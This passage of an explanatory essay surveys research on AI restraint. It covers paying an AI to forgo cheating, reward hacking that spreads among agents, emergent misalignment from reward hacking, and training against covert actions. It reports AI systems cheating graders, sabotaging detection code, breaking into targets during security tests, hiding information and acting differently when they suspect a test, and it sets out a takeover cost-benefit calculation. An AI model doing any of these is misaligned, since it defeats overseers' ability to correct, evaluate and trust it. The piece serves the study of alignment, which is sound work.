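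The study doesn't give overall failure rates, and much stronger models have appeared since. Its most useful lesson for testers is that a short test would have missed the problem, because the models behaved as they should at first.

### Paying an AI not to misbehave

Developers could also try to satisfy an AI system's unintended wants. In 2026, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compared such wants to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can get food honestly. Training may similarly leave an AI system with a desire for high scores. If it can get them only by cheating, its developers have given it a reason to cheat, even though they could easily give it a high score.

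The proposal is to find out what the system wants and provide it as long as nobody catches the system undermining its developers' control. Developers would offer a choice between a guaranteed reward, such as a top score or a donation to charity, and a 99% chance of whichever easily provided thing the system wants most. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the system had no preference between the two options.

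Suppose the system has no other unintended wants and believes with probability *c* that developers will keep their promise. Cooperating is then worth about 0.99*c* of the best outcome it could hope for. A takeover attempt that succeeds with probability *q* is worth *q* on the same scale, so the system should cooperate unless *q* is greater than 0.99*c*. If it is 90% sure that developers will keep their promise, a takeover needs at least an 89% chance of success to look better, but if it is only 50% sure, a chance of about 50% is enough. A very powerful system might be confident of success, so Redwood Research doesn't expect the method to work indefinitely.

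A system that already has what it wants may try less hard at its work. Training it to try harder might make what it has less satisfying, much as people get used to a higher salary. A worse problem arises if the system also wants power. Once its smaller wants are met, it might give all its attention to gaining power, much as well-fed citizens who hate their government have more energy to organise a rebellion.

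A system's preferences are also hard to find out. When the proposal's author tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model largely denied having such preferences. It reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity in one of two trials and declined to choose in the other.

Satiation makes a limit easier to keep because the system has less to gain from breaking it. The human aversion to incest may have lasted so well for the same reason. But satiation doesn't make the system value the limit. Developers who relied on it would also see fewer natural examples of misbehaviour, a drawback Redwood Research acknowledges, so they would have less evidence of what the system would do if they stopped satiating it.

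### Cheating among other agents

A difficult task can put restraint under pressure even without an unmet want of this kind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, attributes break-ins by Claude models during security tests to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning about whether the targets were real. Newer models behave this way less often, but still at concerning rates. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning.

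Other agents can add to the pressure. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test contained a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. Agents were forbidden to tailor their code to the tests and told to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the problem. An agent could also cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned its wrong answer.

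When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared file that showed their teammates' earlier code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

A single accepted cheat was often enough to raise the rate, though the effect varied by model. The rate rose from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra.

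Vaid's preferred explanation is that agents treat a cheat's acceptance as permission to cheat. Among lone agents, who had seen no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence explaining that the check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance of a cheat.

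But permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied cheats that had been refused. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet after seeing them, 59 of 172 agents cheated. Seeing a cheat also shows agents how to pass a test that honest code can't. Seeing honest work fail may also matter. When agents saw six honest teammates fail, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty file.

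Warnings from honest agents worked best if they came before the check accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it had an accepted label. In networks of 256 agents where no code had a label, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents said nothing, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

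The effect carried over to new tasks within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty file both times. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% compared with 32%). In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

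None of these agents received further training during the experiments. The same model, with the same rule in its instructions, followed it in one setting and broke it in another, much as a rat's extinguished fear can return in a different chamber. A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna only on its own would have greatly overestimated its restraint.

Claude Opus 5.5 did far better, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it encountered an accepted cheat. That is impressive, but it is one model on one kind of task, and Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Restraint in one area also doesn't guarantee restraint in another, since Claude Opus 5.5 gives a wrong answer to half of the factual questions it can't answer correctly.

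Some agents also object when others cheat. In a Google DeepMind experiment that tbreak describes, agents working on mathematical proofs had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and the agents used it to get fake proofs accepted for the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, for example by checking the fake proofs, warning the others or filing complaints, but they had no means of stopping the cheating.

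### Cheating with permission

In Vaid's experiments, apparent permission made agents cheat more. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that permission can also limit the damage that cheating does to a model's other behaviour.

Researchers taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat. Around the time successful cheating passed 2% of attempts, it also began to do worse on every test of other misconduct, becoming, for instance, more deceptive and more willing to take harmful actions as an agent. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Two released Anthropic models, Claude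 Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no misconduct on the same evaluations.

After ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Soares warns about this kind of narrow restraint.

The researchers had more success when they added a line to the training instructions telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%.

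*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes the researchers' explanation that the model had learned from its original training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. When training rewarded it for cheating against its developers' wishes, it became more like a character who would do that. If the instructions allowed the cheating, the same act no longer implied a bad character.

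The blogger who reposted that explanation objected that a fix isn't a real fix if it depends on the wording of a prompt. That objection is fair if the aim is to stop the cheating, which continued. But preventing the spread to other behavior is still useful, because developers rarely find every flaw in their grading, and a model that cheats only on tests is much less dangerous than one that also sabotages safety research. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed up the result at the UK's AI Security Institute. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they found some of the same spread outside Anthropic's training systems.

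Permission can therefore make a particular breach more common while protecting the model's other limits. Developers need to measure these effects separately, because anyone who counted only the cheating would think the added line had achieved nothing.

### Training on reasons

The study also bears on whether training can turn a habit of restraint into an aim. Both versions of the training rewarded the same cheating, but what the model learned from it depended on the meaning the instructions gave it. If this is also true of good behaviour, the results of training a model to hold back may depend on the reason it learns for doing so.

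Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies on a similar idea. Askell and colleagues generally prefer explaining values to imposing rules, because they worry about what a model will infer from having to follow a rule even when it does no good. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional topic. A model that had to do this even when it didn't help the person might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

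Anthropic wants Claude to keep its hard constraints even when it can't immediately refute an argument for crossing one. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic also asks it to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and this priority isn't supposed to depend on Claude's other values. Anthropic wants these limits to hold even if Claude stops agreeing with the reasons for them.

A limit that doesn't depend on reasons guards against the kind of reasoning that led governments to leave the landmine treaty, but it may remain only a habit. In the constitution, Anthropic tries to avoid this by asking Claude to value the limit itself.

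A small experiment shows that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), encouraged a model to cheat on programming problems and kept only the answers in which it didn't cheat. They then trained the model on these answers with the encouragement removed, and it cheated more often than it had before the training. The likely reason is that the answers included the model's reasoning, which often considered the cheat before rejecting it or failing to carry it out, and training made this kind of reasoning more common.

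In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained models to consult a short set of written principles against deception and reason about them before acting. Across a wide range of unfamiliar tests, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user, fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

That is a large improvement, but the main comparison was with models that hadn't had the training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reasons and how much from practice at behaving honestly. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same good actions, include the reasons in only one copy's training data, and compare the two in situations new to both.

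The trained models also became more likely to say that they were probably being tested. When the researchers varied how strongly the models suspected a test, the models took fewer covert actions when they suspected one. Some of the measured restraint may therefore have been a response to being watched. The models also still took some covert actions after the training.
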